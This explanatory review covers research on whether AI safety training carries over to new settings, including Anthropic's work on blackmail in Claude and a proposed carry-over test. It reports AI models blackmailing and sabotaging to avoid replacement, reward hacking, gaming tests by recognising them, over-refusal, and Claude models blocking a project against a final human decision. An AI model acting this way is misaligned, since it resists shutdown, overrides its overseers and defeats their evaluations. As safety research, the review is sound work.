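Training on 10,000 examples of good conduct is the repair most like an ordinary patch, because the developer applies it to a model that already misbehaves. It was also by far the most successful. When the prompt suggested coding, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time in the original experiments, while the repaired model did so only 0.41% of the time. That was still about ten times its rate with a standard prompt, and GPT-4o without the insecure-code training gave no misaligned answers.

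Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training calling for the bad behaviour. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction and behave normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

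Another experiment used data that had led earlier models to claim to be Hitler, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost never made the claim when given no instruction, but they made it at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs.

Training a model on its own answers made inoculation more reliable, and so did adding written reasoning to the training answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, when the tester repeated the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers alone and 3.1% after training on answers with written reasoning.

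Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. The repairs mostly undo the general shift. This fits the account of spread by gradient overlap, since the model may process an ordinary conversation and a coding template in largely different ways.

### Chat training and agentic tasks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading email, editing files or running code, usually over many steps. A scaffold is the software that connects the model to its tools. Developers do much of their safety training on short conversations and then release the same model for use as an agent.

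In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether safety training on chats would carry over to agentic tasks. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task, and had become misaligned more broadly. They then applied standard safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment on chat tests fell to zero, but in the worst cases up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests. The experiment used a realistic training process, so it is stronger evidence about commercial models than the experiments with recipes and insecure code.

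Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that training a model on short text exchanges is unlikely to carry over reliably to its behavior as an agent, because the two settings differ in many ways. In their example, a short test question tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same situation would find the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would list its options. It would also act in many small steps, each of which might look harmless, and respond to the results of earlier steps. They also cite findings that models which refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents, but they call this evidence preliminary.

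The contract patch could fail when an agent files a company's paperwork. The agent might find an unsigned contract, discover that the tax form accepts only December dates, and enter a December date. Nobody would have asked it to deceive anyone, so there would be no request to refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that even in conversation, models refuse harmful aims more reliably when a user states them than when the model must infer them.

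### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Another approach is to change how a model predicts AI systems will behave, in the hope that it will then behave that way everywhere. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this by training a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens). The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, and each described an AI that had a chance to misbehave and chose the better action. The researchers used them in midtraining, a stage between a model's original training and its later fine-tuning.

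One control model was trained on the same number of documents about AIs that chose the worse action, and the other was trained on no extra documents. All three models were then trained on the same mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

The effect was smaller on tests that were less like the documents. On the multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents, the model trained on good stories did best and the one trained on bad stories did worst. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety. On most of the seven chat tests, the models trained on good and bad stories scored similarly. In agentic tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating and tests for secret rule-breaking, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

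Models given either the good or the bad stories scored at least as high in chat as the model given none. On one test of concern for human well-being, the bad stories worked better than the good ones. Without the bad stories as a control, a reader could have concluded that good examples of AI conduct improve a model's own conduct. OpenAI suggests that any exposure to the subject may have made it more prominent to the model.

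The result comes from one collection of stories and one point in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. It is still a reason for caution about synthetic document fine-tuning as a safety fix, because a model can learn from documents how good AIs behave without behaving that way when it has tools.

### Teaching the principle before the examples

Documents had a much larger effect when they explained a developer's rules and the developer then trained the model on examples of following them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) call these rules a model spec. They first train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec, including the reasons for its rules, and then on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

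Training a model on documents about a spec before training it on examples is meant to settle which of several possible rules the examples teach. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and another to a liking for American culture. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then trained both on the same conversations.

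The copies learned different values. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the cheese conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

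Li and colleagues used Agentic Misalignment as a test closer to safety. In its scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this unethically, for example by leaking confidential data. These scenarios are honeypots, meaning tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The training conversations were single-turn (one request and one answer) and used no tools. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

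| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The second row is the main control and follows the method of OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*. It shows that the documents added something the examples did not, but the advantage depended on how many examples the model had. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000. At the top of that range, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. For Qwen3, the documents cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten.

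The test used a very different format from the training but covered the same subject. The spec was about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The honeypots test whether a model will misbehave to preserve itself, so these results do not show that the method would reduce misconduct with a different motive.

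These findings are also compatible with OpenAI's result. OpenAI's documents contained stories about AIs in general, and the training that followed included no examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents and examples together.

### Examples that a model builds from its own rules

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, a paper from October 2026, reduced misbehaviour on the same honeypots without any documents. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a written spec, adapted partly from the one Li and colleagues used, and had the model produce its own training data in four steps:

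1. It wrote short scenarios in 12 fields, such as medicine and business. In each, the danger came from a malicious user, from instructions hidden in outside material, or from a temptation for the model itself.
2. For each scenario, it wrote two nearly identical requests that differed in one fact, such as whether the user had permission, and listed what a good answer to each should do.
3. It checked the requests and lists against the spec, revised them, and rejected pairs that it already handled perfectly.
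4. It answered each request 16 times with the spec in its prompt. The researchers kept the best answer and its reasoning, and trained the model to produce them without the spec.

This gave 14,274 single-turn requests. A second version replaced the last step with reinforcement learning, in which the same model scored the answers. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour on the honeypots.

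| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| After training on the best answers | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 32.5% |

Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted, but some remained with reasoning switched off. The trained model's reasoning often cited sections of the spec that were no longer in its prompt, so it had learned to recall the rules and apply them.

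The controls suggest the careful design of the requests accounts for only a small part of the fall in misalignment. Zhang and colleagues had the model write 14,976 simpler requests from the same list of fields and dangers, without paired versions or checks. Training on answers to these requests, written with the spec in the prompt, reduced misalignment to 11.6%. Training on an outside set of about 1,900 curated safety examples reduced it to 27.2%.

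As with model spec midtraining, the test resembled the training data more in subject than in format. One of the three dangers in the training scenarios was that the model would be tempted to protect its own goals or avoid oversight, and the honeypots present the same temptation. On AgentHarm, a test in which users ask an agent for harmful actions, the harm score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. That test had less room for improvement, but the smaller effect is a reason not to treat 3.8% as typical.

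SIGMA caused little over-reach. The model scored 76.7 on harmless AgentHarm tasks that used the same tools, compared with 76.6 before. When the researchers removed the chapter on helpfulness from the spec, this score fell to 66.8.

### Rewarding good conduct during reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow bad conduct can spread widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct can spread the same way. They generated conversations designed to require one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm, in one of 12 fields. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant should withdraw the claim.

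The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the intended trait. A control model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only. The model with the trait data did better than the control on 44 of 53 tests, which other teams had mostly built for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and declines were significant on three.

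A narrower experiment used trait conversations only about health and tested the model on other subjects. The model did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests. One test gave it coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On questions from the research on emergent misalignment, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

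Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. So the model improved because training rewarded particular ways of handling difficult situations, and exposure to those situations alone was not enough. OpenAI's experiment with stories included no such reward.

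Part of the gain came from more frequent refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. It also rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, which is over-reach if the extra refusals were unnecessary. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were in a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests were meant to reduce this possibility by using data from OpenAI's products in real use. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the 9.1 points for all 53 tests. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the benefit for ordinary users.

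The trained model was also more resistant to attempts to undo the improvement. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the average score on health and mental health tests fell by 0.251 for the control and 0.119 for the trained model. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the trained model also kept more of its good behaviour than a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Because of that choice of comparison, the extra resistance in the second experiment may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

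### Training against several tests at once

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It saw its scores on three to five tests of that failure but not the test questions. Another test of the same failure remained hidden from the agent.

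For each visible test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which for n tests is the nth root of their product. With two tests, a method that achieved half the possible improvement on one and none on the other scored √(0.5 × 0) = 0. This kept an agent from succeeding by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

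For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. One of the failures was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to process. The hidden test for this failure put the model in a different role, as an agent with tools. Improvements on only one visible test did not generalize. This suggests that a developer who trains against only the test that revealed a fault should not expect a broad repair.

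The methods also made models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues used a check to reject methods that damaged general ability, but it had so few questions that it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

### New settings and entailed cases

Few of these studies derived their test cases from the rule that the fix was meant to teach. Most used existing tests that differed from the training data in subject or format. Those tests are useful, but they were not designed to check whether a fix covers the cases that its rule entails.

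The failures are easier to interpret than the successes. Asking for an answer as a Python string changes the answer's format but not the question, so it is only a new wording in the classification used for the football and contract patches. Any rule against advising a user to commit fraud also applies when the advice is written as a string. The models that Dubiński and colleagues repaired therefore failed on the closest kind of case that the fix logically covers. The agentic failures are almost as clear, because a rule against doing harm surely covers harm done with tools.

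A fix may carry over to a distant setting even if the model hasn't learned a general rule. Honest answers about medicine don't logically imply honest work on code unless the model has learned a rule about honesty in general. It may instead have acquired a broad tendency, as models do in emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis, suggesting that many tests of alignment depend on a few common traits. A broad tendency towards honesty would be good for safety, but it could also affect cases that a rule wouldn't cover, and the rise in everyday refusals may be a sign of that.

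Chen and colleagues required each hidden test to involve the same mechanism as the visible tests but in a different setting. By this standard, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different failures, so a fix for one does not have to pass a test of the other. A general rule against deception would cover both, except where the user has asked for something like fiction. The hidden tests can therefore show that a fix carries over to new situations of the same kind, but they leave out some cases that the rule covers.

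The cheese experiment comes closest to testing entailment, because its test questions follow from a stated value. A model that prefers affordable things should prefer the cheaper of two similar transport options, and the cheese examples alone do not determine that answer. SIGMA's paired requests also come close, because the model wrote them from the spec and each pair differs in a fact that changes the right answer. But Zhang and colleagues used the pairs for training and took their tests from elsewhere.

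Li and colleagues compared a spec that only stated five rules with one that also explained the reasons for them and one that divided them into detailed subrules. Models that had learned only the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. These models had the right rule available but still drew the wrong conclusion from it, and more examples of the rule would not necessarily correct this.

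## Anthropic's attempt to stop blackmail in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. The company then looked for a fix that would also work outside those scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, describes the company's attempts, including some training used in released models.

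In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they could not serve American interests after a shutdown. In a shorter version of their account, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone up to 96% of the time. Two other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

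### A gap in the safety training

Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, another part of training might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered the situations where it occurred, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text. Kutasov and colleagues favour the third. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for conversation.

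To check whether safety training was rewarding misaligned behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of the training on a small Claude model. Misalignment fell slightly and levelled off early, when it should have risen if the training rewarded it. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They infer that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in such stories usually do. The name can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

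### Examples of resisting temptation

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like those in the tests. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. They collected responses, used a judge model to remove any that showed misconduct, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Its average misalignment rate on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed an assistant declining a temptation much like those in the tests. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary safety training worked even less well.

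Google DeepMind researchers had similar trouble with Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits, including blackmail in this same scenario. They traced the blackmail largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the training answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. Removing visible misconduct from a set of answers may therefore leave behind whatever else in them causes the behaviour.

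Anthropic next changed how the model wrote its answers by adding a paragraph to its instructions, then deleting that paragraph before training. The most effective version instructed the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within the rules, and object to a rule it found unjust while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers again discarded any transcript in which the assistant gave in to temptation.

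In one transcript, written without the added paragraph, an assistant that assesses damaged ship propellers has a chance to sabotage a competing system. It analyzes its goals at length, then declines in a couple of sentences. In another, written with the paragraph, an assistant could falsify performance data. It explains why that would be deceptive, notes that the performance measure is unfair, and plans to say so through proper channels.

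Training on answers that explained the refusal cut misalignment to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%. There is fairly good evidence that the explanations mattered. The researchers found similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data does not account for the advantage over the first patch. The choice of action does not account for it either, since the assistant declined in every example. The explanations were part of the visible answer, as the training data contained no separate hidden reasoning.

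None of this honeypot training reduced misalignment on Anthropic's held-out automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient training data, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The model has no tools, and nobody threatens to replace it.

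In one example, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, a rule adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now move faster than the approvals, so the user asks whether to raise the limit for automated action to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number because people who know the grid and are accountable for it should decide. It suggests finding out what went wrong in the earlier incident, and letting the system act alone only when its measures are minor and easy to reverse.

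The table compares the results for Sonnet 4 on the three honeypot tests.

| Training data | Amount | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, misconduct removed | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

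The advice data worked as well as the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score on an older version of the automated audit, a score the honeypot data had not improved. In the scenario with Kyle, a model trained on the advice data listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

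Claude wrote the data itself, in four main steps:

1. It chose a principle from the constitution and invented a situation that would test it.
2. It wrote the user's request, then revised it to sound more like a real person.
3. It answered with extra instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
4. It reviewed the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

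When the researchers skipped revising the request, misalignment was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result. When they skipped rewriting the answer, it was 19%, little better than with no added training. Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did almost nothing by itself, and the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. This experiment doesn't show that the explanations were the important part, because rewriting an answer could change the advice as well as the reasons for it. The honeypot comparison is better evidence on whether the explanations mattered most.

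As with Jagadeesh and colleagues' training on traits, the model may have learned a rule that covers both its advice and its own actions, or it may only have acquired a broader tendency. The tests can't distinguish the two.

### Documents and stories about good character

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach the constitution directly. Claude came up with about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, then wrote and revised documents of each subtype. Some of the documents criticised the constitution. The researchers trained a base model (one with no chat training) on these documents and then on a small, general set of chats.

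The training data also included fictional stories. An early set of 14 million tokens, about AIs that follow the constitution, was enough to reduce misalignment. A later set of about 12,000 stories described the characters' inner thoughts as they set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. More text kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested.

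The 65% and 19% are blackmail rates for models trained from a base model, while the advice result of about 1% is an average of three tests on a finished chat model. These figures therefore don't show that documents work less well than advice.

The researchers then rewrote the documents as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats, but the difference on open-ended questions was small. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents, whereas chats may also teach that the assistant makes up answers about itself.

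The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models had learned facts about Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves. When asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", they gave different answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did so.

Later training did not erase the improvement. The researchers applied the same reinforcement learning, aimed at harmlessness, to four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout.

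### Tools that nobody needed

For the last fix, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing safety exercises but kept the same user requests. In most of the original exercises, a user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. Some of the new system prompts tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The model never needed the tools, and a user was always present, so the exercises still did not look much like the honeypots.

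When the researchers mixed these altered exercises with the originals, scores on the honeypots improved faster during training. This may be because the model had previously learned to be careful mainly in prompts without tools, much as some of Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models behaved well only in the usual question format. The size of the effect is unclear, since Kutasov and colleagues call it substantial in their introduction and small but significant in their results. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the gain may not come from the tools.

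### Training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues do not reject training on examples like those in a test. When the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix. Work by Chen and colleagues also supports this kind of training. Their AI agents developed repairs by repeatedly checking their scores on several safety tests, and the best repairs also reduced misconduct in audits that ran over many turns of conversation. However, the agents had to improve on several tests of the same failure at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of any one test.

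Kutasov and colleagues see blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem. Training on honeypots similar to the test could keep the test from detecting that problem without making it much less common. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the later models differed in many other ways.

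Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well because it realised that it was being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives this as the reason the model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. Training on thousands of artificial temptations might make a model better at spotting them, though the experiments on Sonnet 4 did not test this.

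Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the study in May 2026 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, given its training. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are stronger evidence because Anthropic kept the honeypots out of their training. The blackmail scenario was widely discussed, though, so their training data may have included descriptions of it. The researchers ran their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose original training took place before Anthropic published the scenario.

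### Why OpenAI's stories did less

OpenAI's experiment with stories about well-behaved AIs appears to contradict Anthropic's, because the stories did not significantly change its models' average scores as agents. The results conflict less on blackmail. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of the same scenario, and the model trained on good stories did better on it than the models trained on bad stories or no stories.

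The amount of text probably doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, similar to Anthropic's largest sets, and Anthropic saw some benefit from 14 million. But the experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Stories and reports about AIs in general that face a choice between a good and a bad action |
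| Training after the documents | General chats, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Supervised and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning |
| Safety examples in that later training | Some, and many in certain runs | None |
| Control | No documents | No documents, or documents about AIs that behave badly |
| Tests of conduct | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, a broad automated audit | Seven chat tests, secret rule-breaking, cheating on impossible coding problems |

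Later training is the most likely of these explanations. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct its documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to unrelated problems. OpenAI found that the effects of its documents tended to fade during that training. Li and colleagues' results with model specs also support this explanation, since their documents had a much larger effect when examples of good conduct followed.

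The content of the documents may matter too. Anthropic's documents described the character of the assistant it was training, so later chats could build on it. They are less likely to have worked just because they gave reasons, since OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the other action.

Anthropic's evidence also lacks OpenAI's most useful control, a model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs. Without that control, it is hard to know how much of the fall from 65% to 19% came from good examples and how much from any exposure to the subject. Testing both companies' documents with both kinds of later training would help separate these explanations.

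### Later models and new scenarios

Anthropic designed the training, built most of the tests and judged the results, and it had a commercial interest in showing that its models had improved. The central finding does not depend only on Anthropic's account, because Li and colleagues also greatly reduced misconduct on related honeypots by teaching open Qwen models the reasons behind a set of rules. The exact numbers may not transfer, since Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently and that they have no systematic evidence about larger models. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

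The experiments used models that are now several generations old. Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model declines to blackmail someone, researchers may learn less from its transcript about why.

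Models that pass the blackmail test have shown other faults in new fictional scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model works as an agent on a project at an AI company, where researchers plan to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, but the project's leader has made a final decision to go ahead. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, blocked or altered the work without permission in 39 of 100 runs. They told the team each time, and none secretly sabotaged the work.

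These rates do not estimate how often Claude would do this in real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one partly by trying it on Opus 4.5. The result is still evidence about carry-over, because a model that had fully learned to object openly and leave the final decision to humans would have stopped after objecting.

Lindsey was also more cautious than the blackmail scores would lead one to expect. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The advice experiment shows that a small, carefully written dataset can improve behaviour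 in a very different setting, but Lindsey's statement suggests that Anthropic has not yet achieved this reliably.

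## How to measure whether a fix carries over

To find the cases a safety fix should have covered but missed, a developer has to derive test cases from the rule the fix was meant to teach. The example here is the contract patch, but the same steps work for a corrected fact.

### The test procedure

1. Write down the rule and its exceptions. The model should not help anyone deceive others about when the parties signed a document, but it should help with openly stated effective dates and with fiction.
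2. Derive cases of all five kinds: new wordings of the trained requests, logically equivalent requests, direct consequences, consequences that need a further fact, and cases outside the rule.
3. Have people confirm that the rule settles each case.
4. Keep all of these cases out of training.
5. Run the same cases on the model before and after the patch.
6. Add versions that resemble the training data in style.

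Beginning with a rule instead of a list of observed failures may also save work. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, consider a model that fails in M situations, which fall into K equal groups, each with a shared cause. In each round, one situation comes up at random. A developer who repairs only that situation, and succeeds with probability p, needs on average

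(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

rounds to repair them all. For a developer who tries to repair the whole group each time, K replaces M in the formula. With 1,000 situations in 50 groups, single repairs take about 8,300 rounds even if 90% of attempts succeed. Group repairs take about 750 rounds if only 30% succeed.

The calculation assumes perfect carry-over, meaning that a successful group repair fixes every situation in the group. An example from Chang and colleagues shows why a developer should test that assumption. A car using a driver-assistance system hit a parked fire truck in 2023, and in 2025 the same system failed around a parked school bus. Chang and colleagues suggest that the maker had patched the fire-truck case without fixing the general one, though they infer the patch only from a lack of later reports.

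People need to check the test cases because written rules leave gaps. In October 2025, Anthropic described a study that used more than 300,000 queries in which values conflicted and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in developers' specifications. For the contract patch, two people could read each request beside the rule, without seeing the model's answer, and mark it "refuse", "help" or "undecided". The tester would then drop the undecided cases and any on which they disagree.

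This check is stricter than the ones editing tests usually get. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 RippleEdits questions by hand and found that all of them made sense, which a question like "The capital of Hilary Clinton is" would not. They did not report checking whether each expected answer followed from the edit.

Splitting a list of prompts at random can leak test cases into training, because two wordings of one request could land on opposite sides of the split. Singh kept every subject entirely in training or entirely in testing. Likewise, if the contract test includes consent forms, no training example should mention them.

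Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should collect several answers to each prompt. The tester should also confirm that the patch is in place. Singh found that one setting in a common editing library restores the original weights before the test begins, so the tester ends up scoring the unedited model.

Scoring causes errors too. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the choice of metric can change which editing method ranks first. They also found that searching an answer for the expected words tends to count wrong answers as right. Refusals are at least as hard to score, since a model can decline to falsify a date and then explain how to do it by resetting the clock. People should label a sample of the answers to check the scoring program.

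Some test prompts should resemble the examples that caused the fault, because some repaired models misbehaved only on such prompts. For example, if a model learned to backdate documents by training on fill-in contract templates, some test requests should use that kind of template.

### Three controls

A low failure rate after the patch is weak evidence that the fix carried over if the model rarely failed before it. For example, if the model already refused to falsify consent forms, its later refusals don't show that the fix carried over. The tester should therefore set aside the cases the model already handled and use them only to check whether the patch broke any. When a request depends on a further fact, such as whether signing software can take its date from the computer's clock, the tester should also ask the model about that fact separately.

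As another control, the tester can put the rule in the unpatched model's prompt. If the model then refuses a request that the patched model accepts, it can understand the rule and apply it to that case, so the fault lies in what the patched model learned from training. If it still accepts the request, more training examples of the same sort may not help. For requests that need a further fact, the tester can run this control with and without the fact in the prompt. The comparison slightly favours the prompt, because placing a rule about signing dates just above a request also hints that the date matters.

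The remaining control uses cases outside the rule, because a model that refused everything involving a contract would get a perfect score on the entailed cases. The most useful outside cases each differ from an entailed case in a single fact. For example, the entailed case might be a request for a contract signed in January to carry only a December date, and the outside case a request for the same contract to state both the January signing date and the December effective date. The tester should also run the outside cases with the rule in the prompt, since a prompt can cause needless refusals too.

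### The carry-over ratio

Let f be the share of prompts in a set on which the model fails. The share of failures that a patch removes is

r = (f before − f after) / f before.

When a test's score is simply its success rate, this equals the measure of improvement that Chen and colleagues gave their research agents. The carry-over ratio is then

r on entailed cases / r on direct cases,

where direct cases are new wordings of the trained requests. This ratio is a definition made here for illustration, not an established measure. A value of 1 means that the patch removed the same share of failures from both sets, and 0 means that it did nothing for the entailed cases. Dividing by the direct share separates how far a patch reaches from how strong it is. A weak patch that removes half the failures in both sets has a ratio of 1.

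The table applies the ratio to the contract patch, using invented numbers with 200 prompts in each set. The entailed set contains equivalent requests and direct consequences, and requests that need a further fact are in a separate set. For cases outside the rule, failure means a wrongful refusal.

| Set | Failures before | Failures after | Share removed | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% | 3% | 95% | – |
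| Entailed | 55% | 35% | 36% | 0.38 |
| Needs a further fact | 52% | 47% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Entailed, with the rule in the prompt instead of the patch | 55% | 10% | 82% | – |
| Outside the rule | 2% | 9% | – | – |

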